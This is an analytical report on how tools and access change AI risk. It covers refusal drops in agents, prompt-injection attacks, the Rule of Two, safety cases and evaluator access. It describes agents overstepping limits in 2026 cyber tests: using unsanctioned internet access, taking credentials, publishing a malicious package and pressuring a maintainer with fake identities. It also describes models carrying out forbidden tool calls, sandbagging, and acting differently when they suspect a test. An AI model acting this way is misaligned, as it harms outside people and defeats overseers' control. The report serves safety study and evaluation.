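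An evaluator who counts any success in five runs is measuring the risk from someone who can fail four times without consequences. That may describe an attacker working on a stolen copy of some software. If the first failed attempt alerts a security team, the chance of success on one attempt is a better measure of the risk.

Sometimes a tool improves a model's score by letting it look up the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the published repair from GitHub, where the project's developers had posted it. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Finding an existing repair is useful, so web access did change what the agents could do, but the scores were a poor measure of their skill at repairing new faults.

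Games and coding tests also give quick, clear feedback, and the gains from memory and computing power may be smaller where feedback is slow or unclear. ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A fraudster whose targets don't reply learns little from each failure, so a large token budget might help less with fraud than with programming.

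Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. If performance is still rising when a test reaches its token limit, as it was for Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens, the score is a lower bound on what the system can do. None of these tests measures whether a system would use an ability unprompted, which access to tools may also affect.

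## How access changes a system's behaviour and the damage it can do

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and most tests of that training cover only what the model writes. A model with tools can also act on a request. Several experiments have found that the same model usually refuses harmful requests less often when it has tools. Access to tools can therefore raise a system's risk even if the system has learned nothing new. Access also affects who can influence the system and how far its mistakes spread.

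### The same request with and without tools

An early benchmark, BrowserART, sent harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window and to a browser agent built on the same model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that 12% of the requests succeeded in chat and 74% with the agent, rising to 100% when the agent was attacked with a combination of jailbreaks. The survey also describes a model that refused every malicious task in a set when it ran alone, but failed to refuse 46.6% of them when it ran as a web agent. AgentHarm, another benchmark from that period, scores agents and has no chat figure for comparison, but it showed that agents could carry out harmful requests without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 reached a harm score of 82.2% on direct requests.

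Besides having tools, a browser agent usually has a longer system prompt than a chatbot and an instruction to get things done, and either might weaken its refusals. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, added these differences one at a time. They gave AgentHarm's harmful requests to eight open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), first in a plain chat and then with a system prompt that encouraged tool use. In the third condition, the models could see the relevant tools but were told to reply in ordinary prose. In the fourth, they were told to carry out the request. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused.

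| Model | Plain chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, reply in prose | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
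| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

The agent prompt alone made little difference to refusals. Making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop in refusals, depending on the model. The system prompt in that condition still told the models to call tools, which conflicted with the instruction to reply in prose. When the researchers removed the conflict, visible tools still accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop.

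These drops in refusal rates understate the change in risk, because the harm comes from the requests that a model complies with. Gemma-4-12B had the smallest drop, 15.5 points, but the share of requests it complied with more than tripled, from 6.5% to 22%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from about 6% to 90%. Chat scores were also a poor guide to which models would keep refusing when told to act. Qwen3-32B refused slightly more often than Gemma-4-12B in chat, but less than half as often when told to act.

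The models still seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when they have tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found a pattern in each model's internal activity that separates the two in chat, and the same pattern still separated them fairly well when tools were present. But when requests scored as equally harmful on this internal measure, the models refused less often with tools. The gap was widest for the third of requests that scored as least harmful, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower. Tools seem to raise the level of apparent harm at which a model refuses. The study doesn't establish which stage of training causes this.

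The scoring could explain part of the gap, because a second model judged the chat replies while a program checked the tool runs for particular calls. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, and a model that reasons at length before acting might behave differently.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat also refuse it when they have tools. They gave five open-weight models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and counted only the harmful ones that a model had refused in chat. When tools were available, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of these requests led to a forbidden tool call. Safety reminders in the system prompt brought Gemma 3 27B down from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3-14B only from 63% to 39%. The tool versions of the requests also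 differed in wording, because they named particular tools, and rewording the chat requests might have got past some of the refusals too.

Command R's figure is low partly because it rarely uses tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models of early 2026 with mock tools. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of the runs designed to elicit one, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Safety that comes from not using tools is fragile, because a company that connects a tool usually wants the model to use it.

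The study compares a model's tool calls with its closing message in the same run, and has no chat-only condition. The calls and the message were often inconsistent. Even with a system prompt instructing the models to check that each call was authorised, 219 of roughly 4,500 runs contained a forbidden call and ended in a refusal. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them.

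Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. They would include a model that opened a patient file, saw what it was and declined to pass it on. That is a fairly minor breach if the tool can only read, but if the tool had sent a payment, the refusal would have come too late. In another run, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak attempt in its written reasoning, then proposed to go ahead and "let the access controls handle" permission, and requested four production secrets. The controls blocked the requests, but the same reasoning would have been a mistake on a system without them.

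Access can make a system more harmful while making it less capable. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares scientific agents with their base models. In one comparison, an agent called DrugAgent scored 34 points lower than its base model on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, but the success rate of harmful requests was 70 points higher. A scaffold that interferes with a model's answers can apparently also interfere with its refusals. An evaluator who relied on the GPQA score to judge safety would have wrongly concluded that the agent was safer than its base model.

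The refusal experiments suggest that Sharkey and colleagues' diagram should include an arrow from access to the propensities a system shows. An analyst estimating the risk from an agent therefore can't rely on refusal results from a chat test.

It is less clear how far the numbers apply outside the laboratory. The tools in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests were fake and returned planted data, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in real use. Most of the requests were also openly harmful. The experiments measure the probability of a bad action once somebody has asked for one, but not how often real users ask. The direction of the effect is well supported, since it appears across different tasks, scoring methods and model families, but its size varies so much between models that a company would have to measure it for its own system.

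### Private data, outside text and a way to send it

Malicious users can misdirect an agent, but so can outsiders who hide instructions in the material it reads. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for this kind of attack. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three kinds of access that together let an outsider steal data: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out.

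Such attacks work because a language model receives the user's request, the company's rules and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and can't reliably identify whose instructions it should follow. The office assistant in the earlier leak calculation had all three kinds of access.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such a weakness, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to assistants from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Slack. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. They changed the access because they had no reliable way to stop the model from following the instructions. New products have had the same problem. Later in 2025, Willison noted a demonstration in which text on a web page led Antigravity, Google's new programming tool, to gather credentials and send them out.

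Users can easily create this combination by accident. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, encourages them to mix tools from different suppliers, and no single supplier sees the whole set. A single tool can also provide the whole combination. GitHub's official connection let an assistant read public comments that anyone could write, read private code, and publish changes. An auditor who only counted tools might have missed that this one supplied everything an attacker needed.

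Willison is sceptical of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If an attacker can try 50 different wordings and the filter has an independent 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but an attacker can also learn from failed attempts and adapt.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

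- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change the state of something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three of Meta's properties shouldn't operate without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Willison's version concerns data theft, whereas Meta's third property also covers changes the agent makes. For example, an attacker who gets an agent to delete a company's files does damage without receiving any data.

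The rule limits what a system can do, whichever property the designer gives up. Meta's example is an assistant that manages a person's email. If it reads only messages from trusted senders, it can't summarise the rest of the inbox. If it has no access to private data, it can't look up earlier correspondence. If it can write only to approved recipients, a person has to handle messages to everyone else. Meta acknowledges the friction and the lost functions but gives no measurements of either.

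Requiring human approval lets the assistant keep its functions but takes up somebody's time. If the assistant drafts 200 messages a day and each takes half a minute to check, approvals take 100 minutes a day, which may be more time than the assistant was saving. Meta also warns that approval works poorly for background processes, since nobody is there to give it.

Separating the properties in time can avoid some of the drawbacks. An agent can read the open web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens an internal system. That ability has to stay off for the rest of the session, because any hostile instruction the agent read on the web is still in its context.

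Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes, excessive privileges, or people who use an agent to attack others. An agent with no private data satisfies the rule even if it can act on the whole internet, so an agent with only two of the properties can still harm people outside the company.

### Users, speed and the chance to undo a mistake

The damage an action does also depends on how many people and systems it affects before someone stops it. Suppose a faulty assistant deletes one record a second and a confused clerk deletes one a minute. If a supervisor notices after ten minutes, the assistant will have deleted 600 records and the clerk ten. A fast system therefore needs faster monitoring than the person it replaced, even if it makes no more mistakes per task.

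Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the company's Mythos 5 model had internet access by mistake and published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed the package after roughly an hour, which prevented new victims but did not help the 15 real systems that had already downloaded and run it. One of those systems was at a security company, and the model had already used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.

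Cartagena and Teixeira point out that people can filter or ignore harmful text, but a forbidden tool call may have irreversible consequences as soon as it runs.

Treating read access as safe and write access as dangerous is a fair rule for a system that can't send anything out, since a tool that only reads can't delete a file or move money. If the system can send data out, read access can lead to a leak, which can be harder to reverse than a deletion. An administrator who can restore a deleted folder from a backup still can't make a stranger forget a leaked medical record. Write actions also vary in how easily they can be reversed. It is easy to undo a change to a shared document that keeps old versions, sometimes possible to recall a bank transfer, and usually too late to recall an email. An auditor who labels a tool "read" or "write" therefore still needs to know what reversing its worst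 action would take, and how long that would remain possible.

More users mean more opportunities for harm, which the risk formula already includes. When many users rely on the same system, failures can also happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 companies has an assistant with a 1% chance of a disastrous failure in a given year. If the assistants fail independently, about ten companies will have a disaster in a typical year. If all the companies share one system that fails everywhere at once, there is a 99% chance of no disasters and a 1% chance of 1,000. The expected number is ten in both cases, but with the shared system, every company could need help on the same day.

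### Access that nobody intended

The Rule of Two assumes that an attacker exists and that the designer knows what the agent can access. In the incidents of 2026, nobody planted hostile instructions, and the people in charge were sometimes wrong about what the agents could access. In October, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that calls such events "control incidents". According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, a control incident is a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or its oversight, with no operator or adversary directing it.

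Anthropic and the UK's AISI have both published first-hand accounts of incidents during cybersecurity tests. In both sets of tests, an agent had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

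| Case | Planned access | Access present | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A simulated network without internet | The live internet as well | The model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5, one run | A simulated network without internet | The live internet as well | The model published the malicious package that 15 systems ran |
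| Anthropic: an internal research model, one run | A simulated network without internet | The live internet as well | The model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped |
| AISI: mostly Mythos 5, ten runs | The internet, for downloading tools, with the developers' misuse filters off | As planned | An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused |

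Anthropic's review followed an incident at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

In Anthropic's cases, the prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the company and an outside evaluation firm had left the connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise, but they differed in how they responded to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that they were real in all four of its runs but carried on. Mythos 5 considered early on that they might be, reasoned that they weren't, and never returned to the question. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to. Anthropic notes that this pattern would fit an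 improvement from older to newer models, but that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish one.

The prompt here contradicted the access the models had, and that contradiction may have done as much harm as the open connection. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. Nobody has rerun the exercise to test this, but it is plausible given Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that merely showing a model its tools changes its behaviour. Both suggest that what a system reads about its access matters as well as the access itself.

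A false belief explains less of AISI's case. AISI says the evidence is mixed and it can't yet tell when the agent understood that its actions were real. An error in some prompts led the agent to conclude that there was no legitimate solution, but in other runs it went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed. In October, Anthropic published its own review of Mythos 5's behaviour in that test. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the company found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". This remained true even after the company told the model that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions.

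Ten runs in 122 should not be read as a failure rate, because the task was hard and AISI had switched off filters that ordinary customers can't switch off. The runs were also not independent. One agent had left public messages, accounts and other material for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so one lapse could encourage others. This makes the apparent difference between the models less reliable. Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 it made, while GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in one of its 35 runs.

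### Reachable capabilities or configuration error

In some of these incidents the system extended its own access, and in others people had connected something by mistake. The two call for different checks. An auditor could find a mistaken connection from a correct inventory of connections, but to assess reachable capabilities they would have to forecast what else the system could obtain from those connections.

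The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case of reachable capability. The agents' planned access gave them no route to Hugging Face, but they obtained one from inside the test environment. An audit that listed only what they could do with their initial access would not have included an attack on Hugging Face.

Two of Anthropic's three incidents began as configuration errors and mostly remained so. With a live connection, Opus 4.7 and the research model could attack a poorly protected website from the start, so such an attack was among their contextual capabilities. The auditors' mistake would have been in *a₀*, the list of affordances that the system has today. Anthropic makes the same distinction, calling the incidents closer to a failure of operations than of the model and contrasting its open connection with OpenAI's breakout. The company has an obvious interest in that reading, and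 it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published the report, but the facts it gives support the reading for these two incidents.

Mythos 5's package involved both a configuration error and a growing reach. The open connection was an error, but the model then obtained accounts that it needed and didn't have, and its package gave it access to machines that it had no prior information about. Each step made another possible, as in Sharkey and colleagues' definition of reachable capabilities. A configuration error can therefore lead to a much larger growth in a system's reach.

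AISI's evaluators had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the agent did not escape the test environment. The evaluators didn't foresee that an agent would use this access to approach people. The agent was trying to gain the ability to change somebody else's project, which its access didn't include, and it failed because a person examined the code and refused. This resembles Sharkey and colleagues' example of a system that manipulates researchers into connecting it to the internet, except that the agent approached a stranger. The case is good evidence that a system may try to widen its access through people, and it confirms that how far the system gets depends on those people. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

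AISI's test also shows the limit of the Rule of Two. The agents read untrusted text and could communicate externally, but AISI had isolated them from its other systems, so there was little private data to steal and they would probably have satisfied the rule. Anthropic similarly concludes from its own incidents that an advanced agent can still be a substantial threat in an environment without sensitive information.

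Reports since the summer describe more cases. An OpenAI agent got past controls on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). No patient records were found among them. Transluce, a research laboratory, described apparently failed attempts to gain access to a Canadian government website, though it couldn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI's agents. On 20 October, about 40 agents that had been given an impossible task and told never to give up probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI, according to a second-hand account, andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). From this brief description, the Medicare case looks like reachable capability. The other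 two are weaker evidence, because an attempt to gain access doesn't establish that the system could have succeeded.

Associated Press reports in general terms that critics blame many of these events on poor security at the companies. That is fair for the open connection in Anthropic's tests, and partly fair for AISI, which admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The unusual traffic that exposed the agents appeared on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. But better security would not have changed what the agents tried to do, and a weakness becomes more serious when the system looking for it is capable enough to find it.

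On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The submission was marked as spam and went no further. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, the same month it halted live internet access for its internal evaluations. The model used the browser its operators meant it to have and gained no further access. The fault lay in the task and in the model's permissions, which let it fill in web forms, including this one. An auditor could have listed all of the model's tools correctly and still not foreseen that it would submit a form to the police.

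## Testing a model for access it does not yet have

An auditor who has listed every tool a system has today still has to consider the tools it will get later. An audit tests the system with one set of tools, but companies and regulators may rely on the results for months. During that time, customers will connect the model to new software, and programmers will write and release new scaffolds. In the notation used earlier, the evaluators observe part of B(*a₀*), the behaviours possible with present access, but they have to draw conclusions about B(*a*) for some larger set *a* that they can't fully specify.

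### What a failed attempt can show

One success shows that a system has a capability, but failures can't show that it lacks it. A model that fails to break into a practice server may lack the skill, but the same result could come from a poor prompt, a missing tool, too few tokens, or deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging.

Running more attempts only reduces the role of chance. If the model fails 300 independent attempts, the evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. Even a rate that low may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The 1% limit also applies only to the prompts and tools in the test, so it may not hold once somebody adds a debugger.

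### Looking beyond the present tools

The obvious remedy is to test the model with stronger tools than it will have in use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes the most demanding version, which it calls state-of-the-art elicitation. Evaluators give the model tools such as a browser, build scaffolds for it, improve the prompts and fine-tune it on relevant data. They practise on separate tasks to keep the final test fair, and continue until they see no more avoidable failures and further work brings little improvement.

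This works if a model that fails with many tools would also fail with fewer. Usually it would, but extra software can make a model perform worse, as it did with DrugAgent, the scientific agent that scored below its base model. Evaluators should therefore test the simple set-up too. They also can't test a model with a tool that doesn't exist yet, but a person can sometimes do the tool's job. If an agent fails only because it can't find the faulty line in a program, an evaluator can point to the line and see whether the agent manages the rest. If it does, a future tool for searching code might be enough for it to complete the whole task.

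Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting did not reveal, so Sharkey and colleagues treat a fine-tuned model's performance as an approximate upper bound on what prompting can achieve. The evaluators train the model further on worked solutions, then give it new tasks of the same kind. Sandbagging is harder in this test because the training pushes the model directly towards correct answers.

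The bound is approximate. It may be too low if the worked solutions don't suit the model, if the training doesn't carry over to new tasks, or if a government has better examples, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning can also set the bound too high by teaching a skill that no prompt would have brought out. A model fine-tuned without a browser may improve a great deal when it gets one, so evaluators need to combine fine-tuning with tools.

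A safety margin allows for whatever the evaluators missed. Suppose a developer judges that a score of 40% on a set of hacking tasks would make a model dangerous. It could set the limit at 25%, so that a model just under the limit could improve by 15 points before becoming dangerous. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) points out that the EU's code of practice requires companies to include margins when they decide which risks to accept.

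The size of the margin is hard to choose because, in the studies described earlier, changing the scaffold moved some scores by less than a point and Astra's by about 80. An 80-point margin would rule out almost every useful model, while a one-point margin would offer little protection. The developer could set the margin at the largest gain that similar tools have produced on similar tasks, though a new kind of tool might produce a larger one.

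Evaluators can also ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. Goemans and colleagues suggest this narrower question in their 2026 paper on gains from outside the base model, in place of searching for the model's absolute limit, which they call an "increasingly elusive target". One test might represent a hobbyist with $1,000 and two weeks, and another a criminal group with $1 million and six months. Evaluators can run these tests in full or estimate the results from a smaller trial.

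The answer still goes out of date, because computing power gets cheaper and, once somebody publishes a good scaffold, hobbyists can use it without paying to develop it. Even with this standard, Goemans and colleagues think developers may be unable to anticipate everything that other people will get a model to do. For restricted assets such as classified data, they suggest that developers work with national security authorities, who can run tests that nobody else can.

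Evaluators therefore have to repeat their tests as important new tools and scaffolds appear. Under the 2024 template, they would watch leaderboards for AI agents, code-sharing sites and new research papers to see how people are improving similar models. They will miss some improvements, because the people who make them may have reasons to keep them secret. Evaluators also need to keep access to the original model. If the company has replaced it, they can't tell how much of a higher score comes from the new tool.

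### How a new tool can defeat an inability argument

Developers can use test results to build a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

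An inability argument is the simplest kind of safety case for an AI system. The developer argues that the system couldn't cause the harm even without any safeguards. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, which covers cyberattacks, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The developer identifies the ways in which the model could cause unacceptable harm. One example is helping a technical person with no security expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.
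2. It chooses practice tasks that require the same skills, and sets the score at which the model's help would become dangerous.
3. It reports that the model scored below that level.
4. It gives evidence that the evaluators brought out as much of the model's ability as the threat requires.

Suppose the dangerous score is 40%, and the model scored 20% with a command line and a browser. Three months after release, somebody publishes a plug-in that lets the model pause a running program and inspect its memory. With the plug-in, the model scores 45%, though its weights haven't changed and nobody has removed a safeguard. The original result is still correct for the tools the model had, but step 4 no longer holds for an attacker who has the plug-in, so the low score no longer supports the conclusion. The company's stricter limit of 25% would not have prevented this, because it leaves a margin of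 15 points and the plug-in added 25.

A new tool can also undermine step 1. If a customer gives the model an email account and a staff directory, sending convincing fraudulent messages to 10,000 people may become easier than any attack on the developer's list. The model could still fail every hacking task, but those tasks would no longer cover the easiest way to do harm.

The baseline without AI also matters. If a beginner can solve most of the tasks with the tool alone, the model may add little to the danger even though its own score has more than doubled.

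The template includes a procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change, and another for taking the system offline quickly if the case fails. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the weights can't withdraw them, so the original safety case has to allow for a much wider range of future tools.

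Google DeepMind has published an inability argument for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, covering scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. According to DeepMind, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and tests found Gemini lacking. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining the argument and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They could not tell whether the "AI model" in the argument included scaffolds, long-term memory and tools, or how the tested set-up compared with the one employees would use. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack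 the same abilities in deployment.

Barrett and colleagues also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The update could do so much damage because it went through a privileged channel and ordinary checks failed to stop it. The case is good evidence against DeepMind's assumption that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, although it was an accident and so doesn't show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose. Barrett and colleagues note that they judged DeepMind's argument by the standards of a release decision, while DeepMind may have meant it only as research.

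### The risk in the test

To find out what a model would do with internet access, evaluators have to connect it to the internet or build a convincing imitation. Sharkey and colleagues compare such tests to gain-of-function research in biology, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities in order to study them. They propose three precautions for tests on highly capable systems:

- evaluators assess beforehand whether the benefits of the experiment justify its risks;
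- only people with official certification run certain experiments;
- evaluators restrict who sees dangerous results, reporting them to regulators but not necessarily to the developer or other scientists.

The 2023 proposal was to apply these rules only to models considerably larger than those of the time, to avoid holding back a young field. The incidents of 2026 weaken the case for waiting, because models in the Anthropic and AISI tests described earlier used internet access to act against real organisations and people.

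Some of the precautions would have helped more than others. A risk assessment might have led someone to check whether the network in Anthropic's tests was really closed. Certification would probably have done less, since the people involved were already professionals and the problem was a misunderstanding between two companies. Restricting access to results could even make matters worse if it kept a developer from learning about a fault in its own model.

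Imitation tools avoid most of this danger. For example, evaluators can give a model an email account that records messages without sending them. But if the model recognises the imitation, they may learn little from its behaviour about what it would do with a real account.

### What outside evaluators can see

How well outside evaluators can use these methods depends on what the company lets them do with the model, which is separate from the model's own access to tools. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) divides evaluator access into three levels and matches them to three standards in the EU's code of practice. Companies following the code should give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define this in detail.

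| Level | What evaluators can do | What they learn about the model's tools and set-up | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the answers and reasoning; use versions without safety training; switch filters off | System prompt; lists of permissions, tools and scaffolds | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tune the model on their own data and see how probable it considered each word | Also how the company has configured tools and data connections | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
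| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity, and fine-tune it in ways of their own design | Also how the scaffold works | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Evaluators first get fine-tuning access at AL2, so an outside evaluator at AL1 can't carry out state-of-the-art elicitation as the 2024 template defines it, and would have difficulty confirming an inability argument against a sophisticated attacker. Evaluators get access to the scaffold's design only at AL3. At lower levels, they know which scaffold a product uses but might have to guess how it works to reproduce it.

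Companies often give evaluators less time than even AL1 requires. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests, which they need to do to anticipate the effects of new tools. They think companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. They found no case of a company giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model.

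Companies have a legitimate reason to be cautious about giving evaluators deeper access, because it also gives thieves more opportunities. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a report for the London defence think tank RUSI. It sorts the dangers into seven categories, including stolen models, compromised passwords and evaluator accounts that remain open after the work ends, and rates how severe each danger is for six types of access. It assigns safeguards to the developer, the evaluator or both, following principles such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time. RUSI also recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluations.

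The ratings came from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not from records of actual thefts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project. The framework covers only closed models. It is more useful for deciding how to protect a given type of access than for estimating how often something will go wrong.

Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI argued in May 2026 that evaluators now need white-box access because models can often tell when they are being tested. When researchers removed thoughts about being in a test from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is stronger evidence that suspecting a test affects the model's behaviour than a correlation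 would be.

A model's reasoning doesn't always show when the model suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of this suspicion 6.5% of the time, but the model mentioned it only 0.8% of the time. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. An outside evaluator with only black-box access can't repeat that experiment.

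Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to at least the model's raw reasoning and internal activity, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and all relevant tools. It also wants outside evaluators to get any kind of access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. Apollo Research tests models for AI companies, so it would benefit from these rules, but the experiments support its main point. It counts some kinds of access as "state of the art" that Charnock and colleagues had placed beyond that standard four months earlier. Since the EU code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, this disagreement could affect what companies have to provide.

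White-box access helps mainly with the problem of imitation tools. If evaluators can suppress a model's suspicion, its behaviour with a fake email account should be a better guide to its behaviour with a real one. Evaluators still wouldn't know what it would do with a tool they never included. In a post of 1 October 2026 on evaluators embedded in AI companies, Apollo Research calls for evaluators to have persistent as well as deep access, which would at least let them examine the model again when its tools change.

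### The missing causal theory

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that more testing can't solve this problem. They say regulators can rely on a crash test because physics connects it to crashes that nobody has staged. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them in a similar crash at 40 km/h. No comparable theory connects a neural network's test cases to the cases that come later.

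They illustrate this with a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests from children. A regulator tests it on six requests, and the toy handles all of them correctly. But every dangerous request in the test happened to contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones did. The toy might have learned to refuse anything containing "help", in which case it would answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". A bigger test would remove that coincidence, but the regulator wouldn't know how many others remained.

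For access, the missing theory would have to predict how a model that behaves safely with one set of tools will behave with another. Testing a model with stronger tools than it will have in use relies on the same reasoning as the crash test, but it is less reliable because the effects of adding tools to a model are less regular than those of adding speed to a car. The refusal experiments described earlier show that predictions can fail badly, since models that refused requests in a chat window often carried them out when they had tools.

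The objection applies to approving a system more than to stopping one. If a model breaks into a practice server, a regulator can act on that without knowing how the neural network did it. A causal theory is also unnecessary when the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will face. If evaluators check 3,000 randomly chosen requests from a product's users and find no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 0.1% for requests of that kind. Medicine often relies on evidence like this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

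New access undermines this defence, because future cases no longer resemble the sample. Once a chatbot gets a payment account, its users will ask for different things, and its mistakes will have different effects. Attackers also look for requests that nobody thought to test. So the objection is most persuasive for tools the model doesn't have yet.

Interpretability could eventually supply part of the missing theory. The experiments at Anthropic are a modest start, because they identified something inside a model and showed that changing it changes the model's behaviour. But they cover only a few tendencies in two models and give no general rule for what happens when a model gains a tool. Mathematical proof is further away. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that even proving a language model always begins sentences with a capital letter is an NP-complete problem, a type with no known efficient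 method.

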